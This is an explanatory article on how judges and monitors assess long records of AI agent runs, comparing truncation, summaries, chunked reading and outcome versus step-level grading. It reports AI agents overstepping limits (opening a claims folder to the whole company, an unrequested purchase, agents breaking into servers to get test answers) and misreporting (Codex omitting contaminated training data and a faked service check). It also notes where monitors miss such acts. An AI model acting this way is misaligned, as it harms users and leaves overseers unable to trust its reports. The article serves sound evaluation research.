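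Once for each kind of work, a model reads outputs from past runs and writes rules that recognise warnings and errors. Ordinary software then processes each new log. It marks each step as ok, warning or error, rewrites bulky tables in a shorter format, and replaces text that repeats an earlier step with a reference to it. If the log is still too long, the software shortens outputs in order of status, starting with the longest output of the steps marked ok. Each status has a guaranteed minimum length, which is largest for errors. The record keeps the type, input and status of every step.

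Suppose a run has three outputs marked ok, of 30,000, 12,000 and 2,000 characters, and one marked error, of 6,000 characters. There is room for 20,000. LiteTrajEval first cuts the longest output to 12,000 to match the next longest, then cuts both to 6,000. The total is now 6,000 + 6,000 + 2,000 + 6,000 = 20,000, and the error message is intact. Within each shortened output, it keeps passages that resemble the task and the step's input, and avoids passages similar to ones it already has.

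Some failures produce no error message. In one test run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, and the agent cancelled the whole order without any command failing. The rules alone flagged something in only 9 of 29 failed retail runs (31.0%) and 25 of 44 failed runs from a second set (56.8%). With GPT-5-mini reading the shortened logs, the counts rose to 26 of 29 and 43 of 44.

Phan and colleagues tested only failed runs, though, so the test gives no false positive rate. They counted a detection whenever the judge named at least one suspicious step, so a judge that named a step in every run would score 100%. A stricter measure counted only answers within three steps of the place human annotators had marked. GPT-5-mini met it for 83.1% of the marked failures in the second set, against 45.4% for AgentRx, a diagnostic tool that makes several model requests per run. The retail logs averaged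 about 36,000 characters, so most of them probably fitted the budget before any cutting, and good results there are weak evidence about what the cutting lost.

In the expense run, the permissions error just before step 47 would probably match a rule. LiteTrajEval also points the judge to steps near an error, so the judge would look at step 47 even though the settings change worked. The table shows what each judge would receive from that step.

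| Judge | What it would receive from step 47 |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, final screenshot | The text of the action |
| He and colleagues, last 30 screenshots | Nothing |
| WebJudge | The text of the action, and the screenshot if the filter rates it 3 or higher |
| Universal Verifier | The text of the action, and the screenshot if it is among the top k for access |
| LiteTrajEval | The text of the action, its output (perhaps shortened), and a hint that an error happened nearby |

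Four of the five judges keep the text of every action, but how useful that text is depends on how the agent's software logs actions. Xue and colleagues recorded some agents' clicks with the button's label, while the record for Anthropic's computer-use agents included screen coordinates. A judge that sees only the final screenshot can tell what went wrong at step 47 from "Click: Everyone at the company" but not from "click (812, 440)".

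### The Universal Verifier against the older judges

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labelled runs from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. They also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model behind the verifier. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Outside annotators labelled another 106 on Online-Mind2Web tasks, with two people on each run. The figures below concern whether the user's goal was met.

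| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa, 106 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
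| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The verifier almost never passed a failed run in the first set, which suits an evaluator worried about inflated benchmark scores, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. On the 106 runs, both older judges with their original models rejected 12% of the successful runs, compared with 31% for the verifier.

The labels favour the verifier in both sets. Its main designer improved it over 32 experiments by measuring agreement on the same 140 runs, so the score of 0.64 was measured on data used to design it. The labelling guidelines also define success as the verifier does, allowing small deviations that a reasonable user would forgive, such as $6 for $5.95. Under WebJudge's prompt for Online-Mind2Web, an agent fails if it sets a price filter even slightly wider or narrower than instructed. Some of WebJudge's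 disagreement with the labels may therefore come from a different definition of success.

The annotators judged each of the 106 runs before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and the table uses the later verdicts. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Against the earlier, independent verdicts, the verifier's kappa was 0.39 and its false negative rate was 62%. The annotators' agreement with one another at that stage was 0.57. Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other holds only for labels given after people had read its verdict.

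Annotators sometimes had good reason to change their verdicts and weren't just deferring to the verifier. One had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche that met several conditions, because the agent had set all the filters correctly. The verifier pointed out a cheaper car that was still visible in the results. The verifier probably looks too strict when judged against the independent verdicts and too accurate when judged against the informed ones. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the older judges compare with the independent verdicts, so we don't know how much of the verifier's lead would remain on that comparison.

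### How much of the gain comes from the screenshots

Rosset and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5.2 results that the verifier's advantage comes from how it scores screenshots and not merely from a stronger model. The results do suggest that a stronger model isn't enough, since both older judges remained well behind the verifier when run on GPT-5.2. The newer model made them stricter, with fewer false positives and more false negatives, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell from 0.44 to 0.33. But the results don't show that the verifier's way of scoring screenshots explains its advantage.

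The reverse test, running the verifier on older models, shows that the model matters too. With GPT-4o at every step, the verifier's kappa on the 140 runs was 0.53, against 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge with the same model, but its false positive rate was 36%. With o4-mini, its kappa was 0.59, against 0.44 for WebJudge, and its false positive rate was 15%. The verifier's design therefore improved agreement with both models, but its false positive rate was near zero only when a recent model did the scoring. Small differences in kappa mean little, because the verifier's kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts in one series of experiments.

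Screenshot selection is only one of the design's many parts. From the record of their own experiments, Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa, though they call this estimate anecdotal. For a task that involved finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, an early rubric also demanded ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. A good run failed with 5 out of 9 points under that rubric and passed with 5 out of 6 under the corrected one. The same mistake and correction could have occurred whichever parts of the run the judge saw.

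The rest of the gain comes from screenshot selection, the double scoring, the search for side effects and the final verdict, in unknown proportions. In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues credit the rubric, the double scoring and the verdict stage, and don't mention the screenshots. The judges' other inputs also differ, since the WebVoyager judge doesn't get the list of actions and WebJudge doesn't get the agent's answer. A cleaner test would keep the verifier's rubric, model and scoring fixed and change only the screenshots, giving it the last 30, then WebJudge's selection, then its own selection. Rosset and colleagues report no such test.

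### Does accuracy fall as runs get longer?

A judge might do worse on longer runs even when it receives the full record, because it has to find a few important details among many unimportant ones. Xue and colleagues sorted Operator's runs by number of steps and found that both the final-screenshot judge and the WebVoyager judge agreed with people significantly less on longer runs. They attribute the decline to missing steps for the final-screenshot judge and to too many screenshots for the WebVoyager judge. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high up to about 80 steps.

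All three judges read the same runs, so harder tasks alone cannot explain why they diverged, but the mix of successes and failures might. Operator's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones, so the longer groups contain more failures. A judge that passes failed runs too easily will agree with people less often in those groups, even if run length doesn't affect its judgment.

Suppose the WebVoyager judge wrongly passes 45% of failures and wrongly fails 24% of successes at every length, its rates on the 140 runs above. If 80% of short runs succeed, it agrees with people on 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 55% = 72% of them. If 20% of long runs succeed, it agrees on 0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 55% = 59%. WebJudge, which wrongly passes 22% of failures and wrongly fails 33% of successes, would agree on 69% of the short runs and 76% of the long ones. The WebVoyager judge would seem to get worse with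 length and WebJudge to get better, even though their error rates stay the same. Reporting the two error rates separately for each length would remove this effect.

The mix of successes and failures can be very uneven. Rosset and colleagues divided AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 human-labelled web runs, by whether the agent had used up its allowed steps. Of the 707 runs where it had, 663 were failures, so a judge that marked them all as failures without reading them would be right 94% of the time.

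*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in 148 logs from agents that answered research questions or fixed software. Human experts had marked 841 errors, and models had to identify each error's type and the step where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors in the research logs and 5% in the software logs. Scores on all three measures tended to be lower for longer logs, with correlations of −0.38 for finding the right step and about −0.29 for the other two.

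These correlations are modest and reflect several causes. The software logs were longer on average than the research logs, and models did worse on them, but they also record a different kind of work by a different agent. Long logs may also come from harder tasks. Some logs were too long for some models. The longest research log was about 7.5 million tokens, and three of the eight models could not process the software logs. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably score higher, but their scores would not separate the causes either.

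A controlled test of length bias would lengthen a run without changing anything else about it. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a version of this test, which adds redundant copies of steps to a correct run and asks a judge to choose between the original and the padded run. The judge's bias is measured as the share of cases in which it prefers the padded run. The paper gives no results for agent runs. The only results for this kind of bias are for short written answers, where one judge with 7 billion parameters preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of cases in English and 25% in Hindi, based on 40 judgements in each language.

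None of these studies separates the length of a run from its difficulty. KC's padding could also do this for judges that give a pass or a fail. The tester would take successful and failed runs that fit easily into the context window, add harmless steps until they are two, five and ten times as long, and measure both error rates at each length. The right verdict on each run would stay the same, so any change in the error rates would come from the added length.

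## Judging from summaries, and what they lose

When a developer truncates a record, the parts that remain, such as the screenshot of step 84, are unchanged. A summary can cover all 100 steps of the expense run in a few sentences, including those that truncation would drop. But besides leaving things out, it can distort what happened, understate a problem or add something that never took place.

### What goes wrong on the expense run

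The plainest loss is an omitted detail, as when "The agent resolved a permissions error" leaves out the change to the sharing settings.

A summary can also keep two facts and lose the link between them. For example, a summary might read, "One claim file failed to open. The agent entered all the approved amounts." Both sentences are true, but they don't show whether the amount for that claim came from the file, another document or a guess.

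A summary can hide that a check came before the change it was meant to verify. If the agent had looked at the sharing page at step 3, before changing the settings, and found that only finance had access, a summary might read "The agent fixed a permissions error and confirmed that only the finance team had access." Both things happened, but the sentence suggests that the agent checked after changing the settings.

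A summary may also present an unverified claim as fact. If the agent's closing message tells the user that finance has the correct March totals, the summarizer may write "Finance received the correct March totals," although nobody opened the PDF to check. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that summarizers and memory tools often weaken or drop the warning that a claim is unverified, and that models deciding whether to allow risky actions then approve more of them.

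The best figures on unsupported material in summaries come from compaction, in which an agent's software replaces older context with a summary so the agent can keep working. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries that the agent software OpenClaw produced on 90 app-based tasks, each run three times. They split the summaries into 26,881 entries and had a model check whether an environment output or the previous summary established each one. Neither source supported 17.9% of the entries. The unsupported share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 67.7% for open to-do items and 86.1% for pending user requests.

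These shares are upper limits, and an entry without a source isn't necessarily false. The environment's output never includes plans, but 21 of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected call for decisions or next steps. The user's instruction doesn't count as a source either, so an entry that repeats it correctly can count as unsupported.

Some of these entries led to failed runs. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the action carried out a specific summary entry. Environment outputs supported only 4 of those 29 entries. The most common fault, found in 15 runs, was that the summary had changed the meaning of a requirement. For example, one user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in a note,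 including ones the friend hadn't asked for. When Min and Chen deleted the unsupported entries after each compaction, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the benchmark and model.

In the expense run, a summary could change the instruction "give nobody outside finance access to the claims" to "send the PDF only to finance", which the agent did. A judge can catch this substitution only if it also receives the original instruction.

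### Summaries of summaries

Before AI agents produced such long records, researchers were already using summaries to supervise work that was too long to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to summarize whole novels using feedback from people who had not read them. Software cut each book into chunks. The model summarized every chunk, then summarized the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. Each round shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10. The people giving feedback checked each summary only against the text it directly condensed. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

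To test the finished summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received, but on average the model's were significantly worse. Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the individual summarizing tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors adding up from one level to the next. A reviewer who checks each summary only against its own input will therefore overrate the final one.

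Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that she is being asked to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The researchers also worry about missing themes that build up through hints too minor for any chapter summary. An agent that rounded every expense claim up to the next dollar would cause the same problem, because no single step is worth mentioning but the total is wrong.

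Their models could take in only 2,048 tokens, while current ones can read a whole novel at once, so the ratings are out of date. The method is still used for long records. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses such summaries to watch for misuse of its computer-use models, and call the work early research.

Suppose that each level of summarizing keeps a given detail with probability 0.9. After three levels it survives with probability

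0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. Three levels is a realistic number, since shortening a record of 500,000 tokens fivefold three times leaves 4,000. If the verdict needs two such details, for example the settings change and the user's restriction, both survive with probability 0.729², or 53%.

This assumes that each level keeps or drops a detail independently of the others. Real summarizers probably don't, because a model that found something important once is likely to find it important again. A detail would survive 90% of the time if all three levels made the same choices, and 70% of the time if no two levels ever dropped the same detail. Any other dependence gives a figure between these.

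The 0.9 retention rate is more doubtful than the assumption of independence. It may be a fair average over all the details in a run, but it is too high for a settings change that looks like a detour. If each level keeps that kind of detail half the time, the detail survives three independent levels 12.5% of the time.

### Reading a run in chunks

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) adapts this approach to the records of coding agents. Its system, STITCH, selects training material from runs that may be too long for the judging model's context window. STITCH splits each run's log into chunks, has a model read each chunk, and merges the results.

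A split after a fixed number of log entries can separate a command from its output, and the model may then penalize the agent for an unfinished action or invent the result. STITCH therefore marks each entry as a safe or unsafe place to split. Splitting is safe after an observation or a new instruction from the user, and unsafe while the agent is waiting for a tool. If L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest permitted chunks, chunk k ends at entry

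t_k = min(P_k ∪ {t_(k−1) + L_max})

where P_k is the set of safe points at least L_min entries after the previous split. The chunk ends at the first safe point once it is long enough. If there is none before the maximum, STITCH splits there anyway.

If the expense log records an action and an observation for each step, it has 200 entries, and every even-numbered entry is a safe point. With L_min = 45 and L_max = 60, the first chunk ends at entry 46, the observation of step 23. The five chunks cover steps 1–23, 24–46, 47–69, 70–92 and 93–100. Fixed chunks of 45 entries would have separated the action of step 23 from its observation.

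A model then reads the chunks in order:

(C_k, m_k) = f_map(B_k, m_(k−1))

B_k is the chunk and m_(k−1) is a short memory of how things stood at the end of the previous one. The model returns an updated memory m_k and a list of segments C_k. Each segment has a description, its start and end points, and a score from 1 to 10 for the agent's reasoning and efficiency in that part. The final merge is

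E = f_reduce(C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_K)

in which a model reads only the descriptions and scores. It assesses whether the agent's strategy was coherent, whether the agent completed the task and whether it got stuck in loops.

The carried memory is useful at step 47. The permissions error appears at the end of the second chunk and the settings change at the start of the third, so without the memory the model wouldn't know why the agent had opened the sharing page. But the formula includes only the chunk and the memory. The finance restriction is in the instruction, at the start of the first chunk, and reaches the third chunk only if two memory updates preserve it. If each update has a 0.9 chance of preserving it, the chance that both do is 81%. If the restriction is lost, the settings change looks like a quick repair and may earn a high score. The final model might then read "Restored access to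 the claims folder" with a score of 9, and it can't look further. Sending the instruction with every chunk would fix this and add little text.

The CodeArts team measured the performance of the models it trained, not the accuracy of STITCH's assessments. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 26.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, before training, 34.4% after training on runs from an ordinary filter, and 43.4% after training on STITCH's selection. For two models with more than 200 billion parameters, training on STITCH's selection raised the score by about two points. STITCH also discards weak runs with a statistical model before the chunked reading, so it is unclear from these gains how much chunk-and-merge contributes.

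### Restricting what the summarizer may change

Some designs protect particular kinds of information. *TraceSIR* (2026) shortens only thoughts, actions and observations that are too long, and it does this within each step, which keeps events in order and each action next to its result. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which looks for the critical error in a failed run, has a model write each step at three lengths. Its prompt requires the model to cut the surrounding prose first and keep constraints and plans at all three lengths, so even the shortest version should include the finance restriction.

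In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instruct the summarizer to describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct, so that summaries don't present claims as facts. The summaries help them predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of tasks, and the predictions got worse when they corrupted the summaries. This is evidence that the summaries carry information about the runs, but it doesn't show that a judge could reach the right verdict from one.

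*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes Behavior Judge, which compares several attempts by desktop agents at the same task. For every step, a model receives the action and two screenshots, one from before the action and one from three seconds after it, and writes down what changed. At step 47, the model could write "access changed from the finance team to everyone at the company", which neither screenshot shows by itself. The system then keeps only the changes relevant to the task and adds the first and last screenshots. The filter could still discard this access change, as WebJudge's could discard the sharing page.

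### Keeping a way back to the record

A judge that can return to the original record can recover some of what a summary omits. In *AutoJudge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a model takes a record, a list of things to assess and an output format, and creates several intermediate judges and a final one that combines their results. For long records, AutoJudge combines judging the full trace with a summary mode that has controlled access to individual steps of the original. AutoJudge matched or outperformed earlier judges with fixed designs. On the expense run, a judge in summary mode could open step 47 and see how the agent "resolved" the error, but only if the sentence in the summary gave it reason to look.

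Human reviewers can use the same arrangement. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 ICML keynote, presents a system that gives expert reviewers a narrative of the run, its key decision points, and evidence linked to the source. The speaker does not settle where helping a reviewer becomes automated judgement.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, avoid rewriting the record at all. Their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph is an index whose entries point to original passages, and ordinary software builds it without a language model. For the record of a run, it works as follows:

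1. The software divides the record into units of evidence, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a tool call with its result. Each unit keeps its original text, its location and an identifier.
2. It groups units into behaviours, each made up of a user's demand, the agent's actions and the agent's response.
3. It groups behaviours by task and links the tasks, for example where one explicitly refers to an earlier one.
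4. It lays out the behaviours task by task in their original order and marks which task is current. A model reads this view and cites evidence by identifier.

This keeps actions with their results and lets anyone check a finding against the source. It would probably help less with the expense run, where one instruction applies to all 100 steps and there is little to regroup.

Sun and colleagues tested the graph on their own benchmark, AgentMonBench, which has three parts of 100 examples each. SpecGAP removes requirements from a software project's documentation and asks a model to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specify. SilentSwap plants five changes in each project, none of which the existing tests detect. FeedbackTrace, the part that uses records of runs, takes real coding sessions, stops each one just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made, and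 asks the model to identify that decision and cite the evidence.

The table gives the FeedbackTrace results. "Decision" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's answer matches the reference, averaged over two model graders. "Evidence" is the share of sessions in which the model cited at least one reference passage.

| Model | Decision, raw record | Decision, graph | Evidence, raw record | Evidence, graph |
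|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 | 0.485 | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.415 | 0.480 | 54% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 | 0.280 | 34% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.505 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 | 51% | 57% |

With the graph, all eight models found the evidence in 3 to 12 more sessions per 100. Seven also identified the decision better, but GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse, and the evidence it cited supported its answers less well. On SpecGAP, the graph helped seven models name the missing requirements but not DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose score fell from 0.376 to 0.372.

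Every FeedbackTrace session in the table contains a decision worth raising. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues added sessions that had none. Using the graph instead of the raw record cut GLM-5.3's false alarm rate on those sessions from 36% to 16%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 88% to 84%. On SilentSwap, the graph increased Luna's false alarm rate from 52% to 58%.

In most of the remaining failures, the models had been shown the evidence they needed. Sun and colleagues examined every FeedbackTrace failure by Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (55 to 66 sessions per model, depending on the grader), and the decisive passages were in the view every time. They ran the eight models with reasoning off or set to low, so more deliberate reading might fix some of these failures.

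### Testing the full record against a summary

The FeedbackTrace test compares two arrangements of largely the same text, so it can't measure what summarizing loses. Other work comes closer. *AutoJudge* reports strong performance on both full traces and summaries, but in summary mode the judge can also look up the original steps. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested models as monitors of unsafe behaviour, giving them either the agent's low-level actions and reasoning or hierarchical summaries. In the paper's first version, the monitors averaged 72% accuracy, and summaries improved accuracy by no more than 4%.

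That small gain suggests that summaries can help a judge that struggles with raw detail. Overall accuracy can't show whether they also hid some failures, because a judge may catch more of the obvious harms while missing more of the subtle ones. A direct comparison would have one judge assess the same labelled runs twice, once from the full record and once from the summary alone, and report both error rates for each kind of loss. No such experiment on long agent runs seems to exist.

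### When the agent writes the summary

Sometimes the judged agent, or the model behind it, writes the account that the judge reads. The final reply is the shortest account of this kind, and the reply-only judge in Mohammadi's support-desk test saw nothing else from the run.

Compaction can have the same effect without the judge knowing. Agent systems commonly use the same model to do the work and to summarize it. If the software saves only the agent's final context, a judge that asks for the full record of the expense run might receive that model's summary of steps 1 to 80 and the last 20 steps in full. The judge then sees only the model's own account of step 47. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to preserve the raw trace and record which policy produced each condensed history. They can then revise a summarizing rule, rebuild the summary from the same trace and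 test whether the agent now uses the missing fact.

Sun and colleagues give examples of what an agent's own report can leave out. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work on five research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems. In one, Codex chose a classifier that scored 75.0%, compared with the baseline's 71.7%. It reported the improvement without mentioning that 8 of the 80 extra training examples were altered copies of the validation data, which made the score unreliable. In another, Codex reported that a check of a live online service had passed, but the check had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed both problems when a review procedure required it to inspect the underlying evidence. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once with the procedure and once without, so these cases don't show how common such omissions are.

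An agent can make either omission without intending to mislead, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed. A separate summarizer doesn't fully solve this, because it may copy the agent's claims from the log. Behavior Judge reduces this risk by deriving its facts from the actions and screenshots.

An agent's account is still good evidence of what the agent claimed, which a judge can compare with the record, as the Universal Verifier does when it scores a run with and without screenshots. The judge can also use the account to find the right step to check. An admission deserves more weight than a report of success, because an agent rewarded for looking successful gains little by inventing a fault. If the closing message of the expense run mentioned that the agent had opened the claims folder to the whole company, the judge would know to check step 47. The judge would still have to find out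 what happened at that step if the message left this out.

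## Grading the final state or grading each step

How much of a record a judge needs depends on what it grades. Most of the judges described so far give a single verdict on a whole run. That verdict can be about the agent's final result or how the agent reached it, and a record that is enough to judge the result may be useless for judging the steps.

Final-state grading scores a run by its final answer or the state of the environment when it ends. For the expense task, a checker would open the workbook, the PDF, the sent email and the folder's sharing settings after step 100. It needs access to those things but not to the record of the run. It would catch the exposed claims only if its designer had thought to include the sharing settings and the agent had not restored them before finishing.

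Subgoal grading divides the task into parts, such as entering the amounts, exporting the summary and emailing it, and scores the agent on how many it completed. The judge needs evidence for each part, which can appear anywhere in the run. In step-level grading, the judge assesses individual steps, for example whether each one was correct, useful or allowed. To grade step 47, a judge needs the screenshots before and after it and the user's instruction, because whether changing a folder's settings is a mistake depends on what the user asked for. Researchers usually call final-state grading outcome evaluation and group subgoal and step-level grading under process evaluation.

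### Mathematics, where the comparison began

Researchers first compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, where software can check the answer and a person can check each line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained DeepMind models on grade-school word problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems respectively.

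Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. In one solution that reached the correct answer of 12, the model needed to double a daily number of face masks and justified it by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

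*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more human feedback. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one scoring model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then had each model pick the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained model 63.8%. Because the two models had learned from different sets of solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with their large step-trained model replacing the human labellers, and training on step labels again gave better results.

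Like the face-mask solution, an agent run can reach the right result through a wrong step. Other parts of the work carry over less well. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong line usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers tends to reward right reasoning too. In other domains a bad step can help, as when opening the claims folder to the whole company let the agent finish the expense report.

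Agents can also repair their mistakes. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to stop at the first wrong step, and Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. These rules suit a derivation, where later lines depend on earlier ones. But if an agent typed 840 instead of 480 at step 12 of a 100-step run and corrected it at step 30, the second rule would still count 89 steps as incorrect.

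The scoring rule would also penalize long runs for their length. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps was correct. Ten steps at 0.99 each give 0.90, but a hundred give 0.37.

### Points earned over points available

For agents, researchers have mostly replaced the chain of correct steps with a list of things the agent should accomplish. The Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues gives each run a pass-or-fail outcome, which asks whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a separate process score between 0 and 1:

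r_proc = Σ_(i∈A) earned_i / Σ_(i∈A) available_i

Here A is the set of criteria that apply to the run, earned_i is the number of points the agent got on criterion i, and available_i is the maximum. In one of their examples, a user wanted to know what a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or to be told that there were no flights. Running the search was worth 2 points, checking for direct flights 7, and reporting the seat price 4. The agent earned 2, 7 and 1, for a score of 10/13, or 77%.

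If there had been no such flights, the third criterion would have been left out of both sums, and the same work on the first two would have earned 9/9. If the criterion had stayed in, the agent would have scored 9/13, losing points for not reporting a price that didn't exist.

One early error can lower a score more than once. Rosset and colleagues describe a task to list the members of two bands, Nsync and the Backstreet Boys, and report the net worth of the member with the longest surname. The agent picked Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is longer. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for the list, 2 for the choice and 4 for the net worth. A grader who requires Kirkpatrick's net worth gives the agent 4/10. Rosset and colleagues instead ask, for each criterion, whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point. Looking up Timberlake's net worth was reasonable after choosing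 Timberlake, so the score is 8/10. The outcome is a failure either way, since the user gets the wrong person's net worth.

On a long run, one mistyped claim can make the workbook, its total, the PDF and the email attachment wrong, and a rubric with a criterion for each would deduct points four times for a single typing error. To avoid this, the judge needs more of the record, because it can't tell from the finished PDF alone whether the agent made one mistake or several.

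### Four runs that divide the graders

Variants of the expense run show where the methods disagree. In the first, the agent completes the workbook and the PDF, but the mail program requires a password the agent was never given, and the agent reports this to the user. In the second, it gives the whole company access to the folder so that it can reach a file, then restores the settings before it finishes. In the third, it does everything correctly but also buys a subscription to a PDF editor. The fourth is the run with the mistyped amount that the agent later corrects.

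| Run | Final-state check | Process score | Step-level grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a login | Fail | Full credit | No faulty step |
| Forbidden route, then restored | Pass | Loses points if the judge sees step 47 | Depends on the question asked |
| Unrequested purchase | Fail only if the check covers purchases | Loses points | The purchase is faulty |
| Early mistake, repaired | Pass | Probably full credit | One faulty step |

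Rosset and colleagues treat obstacles such as login walls and sold-out products as outside the agent's control, so they don't lower the process score as long as the agent reports them clearly. Giving up after one failed attempt counts as the agent's fault. Even when the process score doesn't suffer, the outcome is a failure because finance never got the email. A developer looking for faults in the agent would want the process score, and a customer deciding whether to rely on the agent would want the outcome.

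A check made at the end cannot detect a forbidden route that left no trace. Wang and colleagues point to a real incident, reported by OpenAI, in which agents broke into other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test that graded only results. Some unexpected routes are acceptable, though. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who wants a restaurant table won't mind which booking site the agent uses, unless the user has said otherwise.

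Their verifier would fail the run with the purchase on outcome but take off only part of the process score, depending on how serious the purchase was. The outcome label therefore depends on a search of the run for side effects as well as on the final state.

Their list of scenarios doesn't include a repaired mistake. Correcting 840 to 480 undoes the error completely, but restoring the folder's settings does not, because anyone in the company could have read the claims in the meantime. A grader has to know whether the agent undid the harm as well as changing the setting back.

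### Labelling every step

*OSWorld-Pro*, a desktop benchmark from Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to grade agents along the way. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and an agent can attempt most of them only after completing earlier ones. One task, a quarterly business review, has 13 subgoals that start with a spreadsheet and continue through formulas, a chart and a written report that uses the data. The benchmark's 67,264 human labels record which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and, if so, whether the step made progress on it and completed it.

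Wang and colleagues then had models answer the same questions. The table compares the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person working independently. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, penalizes both missed and false detections, and weights "yes" and "no" answers equally even when one is rare.

| Question about the step | Second person | Best judge |
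|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Each question after the first covers only the steps where the judge answered the previous question correctly, so the last two scores are for the easier part of the record.

The judge recognised finished work nearly as well as a person, getting the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right against 95.6% for the second person. Judging feasibility is much harder. Annotators marked 15.3% of cases infeasible, and a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, so 61.9 is only a modest improvement. The judge answered "infeasible" only 5.1% of the time with reasoning on and 9.7% with it off, so reasoning made it more likely to answer "feasible". Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility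 is partly subjective, since a menu option can seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu. Progress is similar, since a step that adds a feature to a program and also introduces a bug could reasonably get either answer.

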